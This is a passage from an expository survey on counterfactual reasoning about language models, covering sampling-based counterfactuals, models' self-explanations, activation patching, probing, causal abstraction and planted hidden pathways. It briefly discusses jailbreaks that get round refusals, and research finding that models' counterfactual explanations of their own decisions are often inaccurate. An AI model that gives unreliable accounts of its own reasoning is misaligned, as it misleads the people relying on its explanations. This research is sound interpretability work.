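The right-hand side of the equation is also the observed rate at which the model gives output $y^*$ on prompt $x^*$, and the rate that would result if somebody set the prompt to $x^*$. Beckers stresses that these quantities are equal but mean different things. An observed 0.7 describes what the model does when it gets the larger-loan prompt, while the counterfactual 0.7 concerns Ana's own occasion, on which the model got a different prompt. The proof shows that, because of how language models are built, we can learn the counterfactual probability by measuring the observed rate. This would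 not work in Ana's structure B, where the approval rate among people with high incomes was 0.8 but her own chance of approval after an intervention on her income was 0.

We treat the model as random even though the computer running it is deterministic. In practice, samplers use a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that starts from some incidental value such as the time of day. Suppose a model ran on Tuesday, and we ask what its most likely output would have been on another prompt. If we take the generator into account, the answer can change completely when we add "and if it had been Wednesday". Beckers argues that nobody asking about the model means to ask about such details. Computer scientists usually interpret programs that use random numbers in the same way, treating the probabilities as basic and ignoring how the machine produces them.

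This is a good argument against tying a counterfactual to the clock. It is weaker against Chatzi and colleagues, who stipulate that the random numbers stay the same and so rule out a change of day. People also normally hold independent chance events fixed in everyday counterfactuals, as Edgington's mechanic did with the plane crash. If a computer had drawn Ana's random numbers before the clerk typed anything, they would be independent of the prompt in the same way. Beckers holds that a language model, as people intend it, has only chances and no such numbers to hold fixed.

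### Stability as an optional filter

Beckers accepts that stability can be useful, and he adds it to his own account as a filter. After an actual output, one discards every alternative whose probability has not grown by a larger factor, and rescales what is left. For Ana, who was refused, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Chance of refusal with a larger loan | Chance of refusal with a high income |
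|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Gumbel-max with the same luck | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rerunning with the stability filter | 1 | 0.3 |

The last column shows that the Gumbel method does more than enforce stability. Beckers gives another case, with three possible outputs, in which stability rules out nothing. Under the new prompt, two outputs have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the third, which the model actually produced under the original prompt, has probability 0. The Gumbel method changes the first two probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, and he sees nothing in the actual run that justifies the change.

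But his filter doesn't preserve the model's overall refusal rate. If the model had approved Ana, the filter would discard nothing when we imagine the larger loan, so the chance of refusal would be 0.7. Averaged over both actual outcomes, the chance of refusal is $0.6\times1+0.4\times0.7=0.88$, although the model refuses only 70% of such applications. The Gumbel method and plain rerunning both give the correct average of 0.7.

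Stability can also seem too strong. Suppose a model picks 1 when all the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are equally likely, and that they would also have been equally likely under a slightly different prompt. Stability implies that the model would certainly still have picked 1 under that prompt, but rerunning the model on it gives only a one in a thousand chance of 1.

### Which purpose needs which method

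An applicant deciding whether to apply again needs the rerun figure, which is 0.7 if her income is high, because her next application will get a new random draw. The Gumbel method's 0.5 carries over the bad luck from her last application. Beckers makes a similar point about searching for counterfactual explanations. The search needs outputs that differ from the actual one, so a method that favours the actual output makes explanations harder to find.

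He suggests a different filter for explanations but has not yet tested it. It would keep only outputs that are at least as probable as the actual one was and that differ greatly from it, relative to the change in the prompt. Taken literally, the filter would discard "refuse" for the high-income prompt and make Ana's approval certain. This might help in searching for candidate explanations, but a lender who reported the filtered probability would mislead her.

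To isolate the effect of an edit, as Ravfogel and colleagues did, it is better to reuse the random draws from the original run than to sample new ones. Reusing them also helps a writer who wants to change one word and keep the rest of the text as close as possible to the original, a use that Chatzi and colleagues suggest. But it requires control of the sampler or access to the model's probabilities, which the most popular commercial models do not offer. Rerunning the model with new draws only requires the ability to send a prompt.

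### Keeping the meaning instead of the tokens

Both approaches so far treat outputs as strings of tokens. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that the same token can mean different things in different settings. In their example, a language model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. The Gumbel method carries over random noise that favoured the token "2", so it raises the probability of facing the lion.

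Pona and colleagues' alternative adds a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious or brave. It infers the luck from the meaning alone, then uses that luck to infer the action's probable meaning in the new setting. It gives more weight to actions that fit that meaning. If the model hid from the bear, we would expect it to choose one of the cautious options against the lion, whatever their numbers. The method needs only samples from the model. Pona and colleagues also prove that averaging its answers recovers the ordinary probabilities in the new setting, which is the check that Beckers's stability filter fails.

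They tested it on 250 short biographies generated by GPT2-XL, after changing the model's internal states to make its biographies of men resemble those of women. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with the Gumbel method. In a second test, they changed the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments and tracked the emotion in the continuation. For GPT2-XL, the emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and in 32% with the Gumbel method. When another language model chose the categories, their method had a smaller advantage, with changes in 27% of cases compared with 54% for the Gumbel method.

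These results show that the method preserves what it is designed to preserve, but they don't show that profession should be preserved. If changing the subject of a biography to a woman also turns a surgeon into a nurse, the model may be biased, and an auditor would want to see that. The Gumbel method can reveal such a change, while a counterfactual that preserves the profession tends to hide it. The user therefore has to decide beforehand which features the edit should preserve. Pona and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the categories can be difficult and that their method needs many samples.

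### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

A language model can also write a counterfactual explanation itself. After labelling a film review negative, it might produce an edited review and claim that it would have labelled that one positive. Researchers can check the claim by giving the model the edited review. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) requires a new conversation for this check, because the original answer could influence the second one. It concludes that these explanations are unreliable.

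Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found similar results when they tested models of several families and sizes at various temperatures. The models often struggled to produce counterfactual explanations, and when they did produce one, their prediction on the edited input often disagreed with it.

Beckers points out that checking an explanation by rerunning the edited prompt once is sound only for a deterministic model. If the edited prompt would get "approve" with probability 0.7, an explanation that predicts approval is reasonable, but a single rerun will contradict it three times in ten. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but then an edit that brings the probability of approval to 0.51 passes as easily as one that brings it to 0.99. With a random model, researchers need to rerun the edited prompt many times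 and compare the approval rate with the explanation's prediction. They could also ask the model to include a probability in its explanation.

The more recent *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often produced edits that changed their own decisions, and that these edits increasingly targeted the evidence people would point to. Guiding the models with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to human judgement, but the edits then changed the decision less often. Readers would probably find these explanations more convincing, and would have to rerun the model on the edited input to discover that they were less accurate.

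## What it means for an internal state to have been different

Anyone can edit a prompt and give the new version to the model. Researchers also make counterfactual claims about a network's activations, such as "had this unit been active, the model would have refused the request". Activations can't be entered in a prompt, so it is less obvious what it would mean for the unit to have been active.

In a deterministic network, the input settles every activation. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a small network as a structural causal model whose only background variable is the input $X$. One equation computes the first layer's activations, $H_1$, from the input. Another computes the second layer's activations, $H_2$, from $H_1$, and a last one computes the output $Y$ from $H_2$. If $H_2$ had been different, then either its equation failed to hold or the input was different.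 (In a language model, $Y$ is the set of probabilities from which the sampler draws.)

On the interventional reading, the equation fails. One overwrites the activation during the run, keeps everything computed before it, and lets the later layers work from the new value. Interpretability researchers call this activation patching, and they usually take the new value from another run. In a typical experiment, the network answers one prompt correctly and a slightly altered prompt incorrectly. The researchers run the altered prompt again, but copy in some activations from the correct run. Asiaee scores the result as

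$$\Delta=\frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{altered}}}{g_{\text{correct}}-g_{\text{altered}}}$$

where $g$ measures how strongly the network favours the right answer, and scores outside the range from 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1. A score of 1 means that the copied activations fully restored the original behaviour.

Under the probabilistic reading, the counterfactual describes how often the consequent holds among the inputs that produce the activation in the unmodified network. Probing follows the same logic, in that researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate how probable some property is, given a network's activations.

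One can also backtrack by finding the nearest input that would have produced the activation and running the unaltered network on it. Because the input is the network's only background variable, closeness is measured as a distance between inputs.

### Two networks that agree on every applicant

Suppose Ana's original lender runs its model as a small network with two hidden units. The first unit copies her income, so $h_1=I$. The second, $h_2$, is 1 if her income and savings are both high, and 0 otherwise. Network 1 approves an application if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 1. Network 2 approves it if $h_2$ is 1, regardless of $h_1$. Since $h_2$ is never 1 for a low-income applicant, the two networks make the same decision on all four possible applications.

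Ana's application sets both units to 0, and both networks refuse her. If we overwrite $h_2$ with 1 during her run, Network 1 still refuses her because $h_1$ is still 0, but Network 2 approves her. The counterfactual "Had $h_2$ been 1, the network would have approved Ana" is therefore false of Network 1 and true of Network 2.

Conditioning on $h_2=1$ can't distinguish the networks, because the only applicants with $h_2=1$ have high income and high savings, and both networks approve all of them. Backtracking can't distinguish them either, because it also leads to the application with high income and high savings.

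| Antecedent | Reading | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_2=1$ | overwrite in Ana's run | refuse | approve |
| $h_2=1$ | condition | approve, probability 1 | approve, probability 1 |
| $h_2=1$ | nearest input | approve | approve |
| $h_1=1$ | overwrite in Ana's run | refuse | refuse |
| $h_1=1$ | condition | approve, probability 0.8 | approve, probability 0.8 |
| $h_1=1$ | nearest input | refuse | refuse |
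| $h_1=0$ and $h_2=1$ | overwrite in Ana's run | refuse | approve |
| $h_1=0$ and $h_2=1$ | condition | undefined | undefined |
| $h_1=0$ and $h_2=1$ | nearest input | no such input | no such input |

The output rules "$h_1$ and $h_2$" and "$h_2$" disagree only when $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1. No application produces that combination, so the probability of any output given it is zero divided by zero. Only an intervention that sets $h_1$ to 0 and $h_2$ to 1 can distinguish the two rules.

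The example generalizes to any two networks that have the same hidden-layer state and the same output on every input. They must map each state that some input produces to the same output, so an intervention on the layer can distinguish them only if it sets the layer to a state that no input produces.

A difference that no applicant can trigger doesn't matter to somebody who only wants to know whom the lender approves, but it does matter to an engineer who plans to disable $h_1$ by fixing it at 0. Network 1 would then refuse everyone, while Network 2 would go on approving the same 40% of applicants. The engineer needs to know which mechanism the network has, and ordinary runs can't show it. Unnatural states are still a concern, because large networks may behave oddly in them, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural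 Networks* that common methods often push activations outside their natural range.

Some informative interventions leave the hidden units in a state that an ordinary input can also produce. Suppose a variant of Network 2 computed $h_2$ from $h_1$ and savings, where the original uses the income field directly. For an applicant with low income and high savings, overwriting $h_1$ with 1 would also change $h_2$ to 1, and the variant would approve, while the original would still refuse. Both units in the variant would then have the values they have for an applicant with high income and high savings, although this applicant's form would not produce those values without the intervention.

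### What a probe can show

The rows for $h_1=1$ show why a successful probe is weak evidence about mechanism. In Network 2, learning that $h_1$ is 1 raises the probability of approval from 0.4 to 0.8. A probe could also read an applicant's income from $h_1$ without error. Yet Network 2 does not use $h_1$, so overwriting it never changes a decision. The unit predicts approval only because high income is one of the requirements for approval.

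Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* about language models that refuse harmful requests. Suppose a probe can predict refusal $y$ from one layer's activation $h$. This shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, meaning that $p(y\mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. But changing the layer might not affect whether the model refuses, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both this layer and the refusal.

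Probing is still a good way to answer some questions. If the lender wanted to predict early which applications Network 2 was likely to approve, it could use $h_1$.

### Interchange interventions

A researcher who claims that $h_2$ *represents* whether an applicant meets both conditions usually means more than that the two are correlated. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes an account of what would make such a claim true. The account starts with a simple algorithm that the network might be carrying out. In the loan example, the algorithm computes a variable $V$, which is 1 if income and savings are both high, and approves the loan if $V$ is 1.

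The test then uses two inputs, a base and a source. We run the algorithm on the base, but set $V$ to the value it has on the source. We also run the network on the base, but set the unit that supposedly represents $V$ to the value that unit has on the source. This replacement is called an interchange intervention. If the network and the algorithm then give the same output for every pair of base and source, the unit has the same causal role in the network as $V$ has in the algorithm.

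Suppose Ana is the base and the source is an applicant with high income and high savings. The algorithm approves because $V$ is now 1. Network 2 also approves, but Network 1 refuses. So $h_2$ alone represents $V$ and settles the decision in Network 2, but not in Network 1.

Network 1 disagrees with the algorithm on only two of the sixteen pairs of base and source, the two where the base has low income and the source has both features high. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the share of agreements to measure how closely an algorithm fits a network. For Network 1 that share is 87.5% if every pair counts equally, and 80% if we draw the base and the source from the lender's actual applicants. Asiaee reasonably asks researchers to state how they chose their interventions, since a different choice changes the claim the score supports.

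We can also copy $h_1$ and $h_2$ together. Network 1 then agrees with the algorithm on every pair, so the two units jointly represent $V$ even though $h_2$ alone doesn't. Copying both units always leaves the layer in a state that some applicant produces, so this version of the test never reaches the state that distinguishes the networks. When we claim that a network represents a variable, we therefore have to specify which part of the network represents it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

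The general theory is called causal abstraction. Write $L$ for the network and $H$ for the algorithm. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let $\omega$ translate interventions. The requirement is

$$\tau\bigl(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\bigr)=\mathrm{Run}\bigl(H_{\omega(i)}\bigr)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. Running the altered network and translating the result must give the same answer as running the correspondingly altered algorithm.

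### Sameness in a trained network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, sameness or difference. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs, as with two diamonds and two smiling faces, or in neither, and no if they match in only one. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

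A hand-built network shows what it is for units to stand for "the first two objects are the same". If numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ describe the objects, two of its units compute

$$\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$$

Both units are 0 if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. Both units are needed to detect every mismatch.

In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues report, researchers trained a network on examples of the task and could not find any set of units that behaved like the algorithm's variables under intervention. They succeeded after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the layer by new axes, each a weighted mixture of units. Interchanging values along some of these axes changed the network's answers as the algorithm predicted. The method, called distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by trial and adjustment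 while keeping the network's weights fixed.

A probe could have shown that the layer contains information about sameness, but the interchange result also shows that altering that information changes the answer in the right way. Geiger and colleagues connect this with three conditions from the philosophy of representation. A state represents a property if it carries information about it, the system uses that information for the task, and the state could misrepresent the property. In Network 2, $h_1$ carries information about income, but the network does not use that information for the task. The unit $h_2$ meets all three conditions. When we overwrite it with 1 in Ana's run, we give it the value it has for applicants with high income and savings, and the network wrongly approves her.

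The third condition raises a problem for the theory. Suppose a trained network mistakes one mismatched pair for a match. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair, but a second algorithm containing the same mistake would fit the network perfectly. By the strict definition, the network then implements the second algorithm and misrepresents nothing. Geiger and colleagues concede that we may have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly worse in order to speak of misrepresentation.

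### Mappings that make the claim too easy

Rotation is one of many ways of redescribing a layer, and the choice can reverse a verdict. Suppose that Network 1 approves when $h_1+h_2$ is greater than 1.5, which makes no difference as long as each unit is 0 or 1. Describe its layer by two new numbers, $h_2$ and $h_1-h_2$. Copy the first from the source, and keep the second from the base. With Ana as the base and an approved applicant as the source, $h_2$ becomes 1 and the difference stays at 0, so $h_1$ has to become 1 too. The network approves her. Network 1 now agrees with the algorithm on all sixteen pairs, although it failed when we copied $h_2$ and left $h_1$ alone. (If the base has high income and low savings, $h_1$ becomes 2, a value that it never takes naturally.)

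Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the mapping may be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
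- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations contain enough information to identify the inputs that produced them. A sufficiently flexible mapping can compute the algorithm's output itself from those inputs, and then choose activations that make the network output the same thing.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this can also happen in practice. They gave models from Pythia, a family of open language models, sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to pick the right one. When the mapping was an eight-layer neural network, the algorithm matched a 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage of training. It did so even when the model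 still had its initial random weights, although the model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained model, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

An untrained network hasn't learned to track who gave what to whom, so if it passes the test, the test is measuring the mapping. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar objection to early theories of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation, and many people assumed that requiring the right causal structure would answer it. The theorem shows that this requirement rules out little unless something also limits the mapping.

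The obvious limit is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, these came close to a perfect match only once the largest model was fully trained, as one would hope. Geiger and colleagues cite many findings in which linear mappings sufficed, in tasks from arithmetic to sentiment analysis. They know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has needed a non-linear mapping, though researchers have found non-linear codes in small networks trained to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues accept that a researcher with good reason to expect linear codes can restrict the search in this way. They object that the test then assumes how networks store information, a question it had seemed able to settle.

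Another reply is to ask whether the mapping works on new cases. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction are the best place to look for an answer. When Sutter and colleagues tested the most flexible mappings on names absent from the training data, the mappings performed badly, which counts against them. But the same mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how unfamiliar the test cases are.

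### Linear mappings can fail too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, weakens the case for relying on linearity. They start with an ordinary English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are". They add one unit that records whether the subject is male or female, but connect it to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. They then choose an axis halfway between the new unit and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Copying a value along this axis from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man can make the verb plural. By the interchange test, the model has a variable that turns the subject's gender into the verb's number, although nothing in the model uses gender that way.

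They call such a variable a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a linear mapping can find one whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along the first direction. They also found the gender-to-verb variable in a real model, Pythia-1B, without adding a unit.

Nobody would have seriously proposed that variable, but their second case is more worrying. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column. If Llama 3.1 8B did the same, copying in "no carry" from the sum of 18 and 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping found one that passed this test well. The researchers then deleted the two dimensions the mapping had used, and the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%.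 Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. If the model had relied on that variable to carry, its accuracy should have fallen much more. They grant that networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on the variable.

Passing an interchange test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a claim of this kind. The counterfactual is still true, since overwriting the activation would have changed 91 to 81, but it doesn't show that the model ordinarily reaches its answer by that route.

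### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort such inferences by Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions, which runs from observation through intervention to counterfactuals. They apply it to a language model that sometimes refuses harmful requests and sometimes complies because of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals.

| Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
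|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go with refusal? | one can predict refusal from this layer | whether the layer produces refusal |
| Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | the change works on the prompts tested | whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| On this jailbroken prompt, what change would have led to a refusal? | that change would have worked on this run | whether it would work on other prompts |

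The second and third questions have different answers in Network 1. If we set $h_2$ to 1 for every applicant, the approval rate rises from 40% to 50%, because people with high income and low savings now get loans. Ana's result doesn't change, although the average could suggest that she would have benefited.

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims about a single prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims about a specified activation in a deterministic network. A researcher can run the same prompt twice, overwrite the activation the second time, and look at the output, whereas Ana can't relive the same year with a different salary. The input is the entire background, and it is known, so Pearl's first step is already done. Rerunning can't establish that "honesty" or "refusal" is the right label for the activation. To test the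 counterfactual "had the model represented the request as harmful, it would have refused", a researcher must first show which change to the activations would make the antecedent true.

Joshi and colleagues have a stronger position on necessity, which they endorse testing alongside sufficiency. Suppose Network 2 also has a third unit that duplicates $h_2$, and the network approves if either of the two is 1. Overwriting $h_2$ with 1 gets Ana approved, so $h_2$ is sufficient for approval. But overwriting it with 0 in an approved applicant's run changes nothing, because the duplicate is still 1, so $h_2$ is not necessary. A researcher who ran only the first experiment might call $h_2$ *the* mechanism of approval.

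The same caution applies to steering, in which researchers add a fixed pattern to a model's activations to make it, for example, more polite. If the model's politeness rises and falls with the strength of the pattern, they have found a way to control it. But the pattern may mix several concepts, or work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, as the parasite features did.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often published claims go further than their evidence. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the experiments supported. Papers often reported a patching result by saying that a component "encodes" something, or that the researchers had found "the circuit". The figure depends on how one reads such words, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some may just be the field's shorthand, so it doesn't mean that half of the findings are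 wrong.

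## Whether artificial internal states support the explanation

Overwriting an activation can put a network into a state that no input produces. Such a state was what told apart the two loan networks that agreed on every applicant. But it can also mislead, much as unrealistic inputs can mislead when researchers score features. The objection has three steps:

1. Patching can create off-distribution activations, meaning ones that the network rarely or never has in ordinary use.
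2. In those states, the output may depend on pathways that stay idle in ordinary use.
3. A counterfactual about a patched activation can therefore be true and still misdescribe how the network ordinarily decides.

### How easily patching leaves the natural range

Suppose a layer has two units, and its natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. The states $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ are both natural. Copying the first unit's value from the first state into the second gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only solid convex shapes in which such copying never produces a state outside the shape are boxes whose sides line up with the units' axes. In a box, any value of one unit can occur with any values of the others.

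They also measured the effect of three common methods in language models. Mean-difference patching calculates the difference between the average activations in two conditions and adds it to an activation. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers reconstruct an activation from a few learned features and put the reconstruction back into the network. The third method was a version of distributed alignment search, which looks for directions that behave like an algorithm's variables.

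Grant and colleagues compared patched and natural activations using the earth mover's distance. This is the least average distance that the activations in one set would have to move to match those in the other. Their baseline was the distance between two sets of natural activations. The distance for patched activations was above this baseline for all three methods, including mean-difference patching, which only shifts activations along a single direction.

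The first step of the objection therefore holds for these methods, though three examples are too few to show how often it holds across the field. Grant and colleagues add that leaving the natural range doesn't by itself make a method's conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and harmful departures

A departure from naturally occurring internal states is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on the rest of the network. If the next layer uses only the sum of two units, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes nothing downstream. Similarly, if a later layer uses only the sign of a positive value, copying in a different positive number doesn't affect the output, even though it may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

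Whether a departure from the network's normal internal states is harmless depends on the claim. Two changes that cancel out don't affect a claim about the layer's total output, but they do affect a claim about what one unit contributes. A researcher may also make such changes on purpose, to check that the network ignores them.

To illustrate the harmful kind, Grant and colleagues built a small network by hand. It adds up three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive. One natural A state activates the first unit, and the other activates the second. The two natural B states activate none. Adding the mean difference between the classes to the B states makes the network assign both to class A, but for one of them the whole score comes from the third unit, which no natural state activates. Somebody who looked only at the network's answers would count this as a success.

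Grant and colleagues report that moving the patched states to the nearest mixture of natural A states removes the effect, and they take this to confirm that the departure caused it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the nearest mixture lies halfway between the two A states, where no input puts the network, and the network doesn't assign that point to class A. The move also stops the other patched B state from reaching class A, although that state had done so through the first unit, as a natural A state does.

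A second constructed case adds a context value and a third possible answer, C. When the context value is low, the patched network answers A, as the researcher expects. Above 0.75, it switches to C, although no natural state would produce C at a context value below 1. A patch that looks safe in the contexts tested may therefore change the answer in others, and nobody can test every context.

### Copying a direction that the network doesn't use

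Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching can succeed through an idle pathway. Their toy network copies a number $x$ from input to output through three hidden units:

$$(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

The third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

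Copying $h_3$ from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$ gives an output of 5, as expected. Suppose we instead copy the value along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two runs differ along this direction because $h_1$ differs, but the patch spreads the difference over both units. The hidden state becomes $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\times2+1=5$. Judged by its effect on the output, this direction looks as good as $h_3$, although the network never uses it.

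Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands over some milk, the model can finish it by naming Mary as the recipient. To do this, it has to keep track of which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this information in a layer of units that, according to earlier work, contributes little to the task. They also found one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then removed the part of each direction that the layer's outgoing weights map to zero, and repeated the patch.

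| What they copied | Drop in the model's preference for the right name | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| whole layer of units | −8% | 0% |
| direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The preference is measured in log odds, and a drop of more than 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average. In the layer of units, copying one direction has a large effect, while copying everything slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of that large effect disappears when the ignored part of the direction is removed. The direction in the residual stream passes the same check, so Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching itself.

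### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the label "illusion" and the evidence. They argue that the supposed illusions are discoveries about a network's geometry. Natural activations usually vary along some directions that don't affect later layers, so we should expect a good direction to have a component that doesn't affect them either.

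They support this by applying the check to $h_3$ in the toy network. The output does not change along the direction $(0,-1,2)$, and removing the component along that direction from $(0,0,1)$ leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the check seems to reject the one unit that carries the signal.

This result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a vector of length one, and $(0,0.4,0.2)$ is shorter. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but with the rescaled vector the patched output is 5, and $h_3$ passes. The misleading direction also gives 5, so the rescaled check doesn't catch it. The toy network's output depends only on $2h_2+h_3$, so copying that combination of units always copies the output. We therefore can't tell from this example whether the check is sound. Makelov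 and colleagues concede that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" are artificial here, because a different choice of axes would make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They point out that in GPT-2 such a choice would have to mix different components of the model.

Wu and colleagues also treat the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They note that a percentage drop in preference can be large when behaviour hardly changes. For example, the drop is about 50% if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This example doesn't fit GPT-2 well, because the model typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1. A drop of 46.7% would reduce those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. That seldom changes the answer, but it is still a considerable effect. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with such an effect would reliably change the answer.

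Another of their experiments, on recalling facts, is more open to criticism because it fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that many directions could make a model return one known answer, so success on this test is weak evidence of how the model stores facts.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the order of the names, they switched about 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the layer of units. Neither group thinks the layer ordinarily carries this information. They disagree about whether a direction that can carry it when patched is a finding about the network or an error of the method. If the claim is about how GPT-2 ordinarily completes the sentence, counting such a direction as a finding would be an error.

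### Pathways planted on purpose

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which patches succeed for the right reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to make a verb agree with its subject, or choose "he" or "she" for a person such as a king. Each planted unit responds only when a particular combination of activations exceeds the highest level it reached on any benchmark prompt, so the pathways are inactive on all those prompts and don't change the models' decisions there.

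If a patch succeeds, Liu and Chen switch off the planted pathways and repeat the patch. If the decision then flips back, it depended on those pathways, so the patch gave the right answer through the wrong mechanism. They planted four kinds of pathway. The first three make some unit behave abnormally, by adding a new unit that is normally silent, by driving one existing unit, or by driving 64 existing units. The fourth drives 128 existing units but keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

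They then tested whether various detectors could pick out these false successes. In the table, a score of 1 means the detector always rates a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Each range covers all four models and both tasks.

| Detector | Some unit behaves abnormally | Every unit in its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearby natural activations, at the patch | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
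| Mahalanobis distance, at the patch | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test for harmful departures | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Distance from natural activations, in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later layers towards natural states | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Grant and colleagues' test adds the unnatural part of the patched activation to activations from other prompts and checks whether the output changes. Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, applies the patch again but keeps each later unit it covers within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer. It then measures how much of the model's margin for that answer disappears.

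Distance at the patch often scores below chance, which means false successes tend to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones do. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change tip the decision, while a genuine success often takes a larger one. So measuring how far a patch departs from the natural range, as Grant and colleagues did, is a poor way to tell whether it worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen's own detector does well on the first three kinds of pathway, but it looks for the same abnormal activity those pathways produce, and they call those cases a sanity check. No detector was reliable across models and tasks on the fourth kind.

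Methods that search for a successful patch are especially vulnerable to this problem. Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models containing one of the first three kinds of planted pathway. On the pronoun task, the planted pathways supplied more than half the margin in 81–100% of the method's successes. On verbs, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two largest models.

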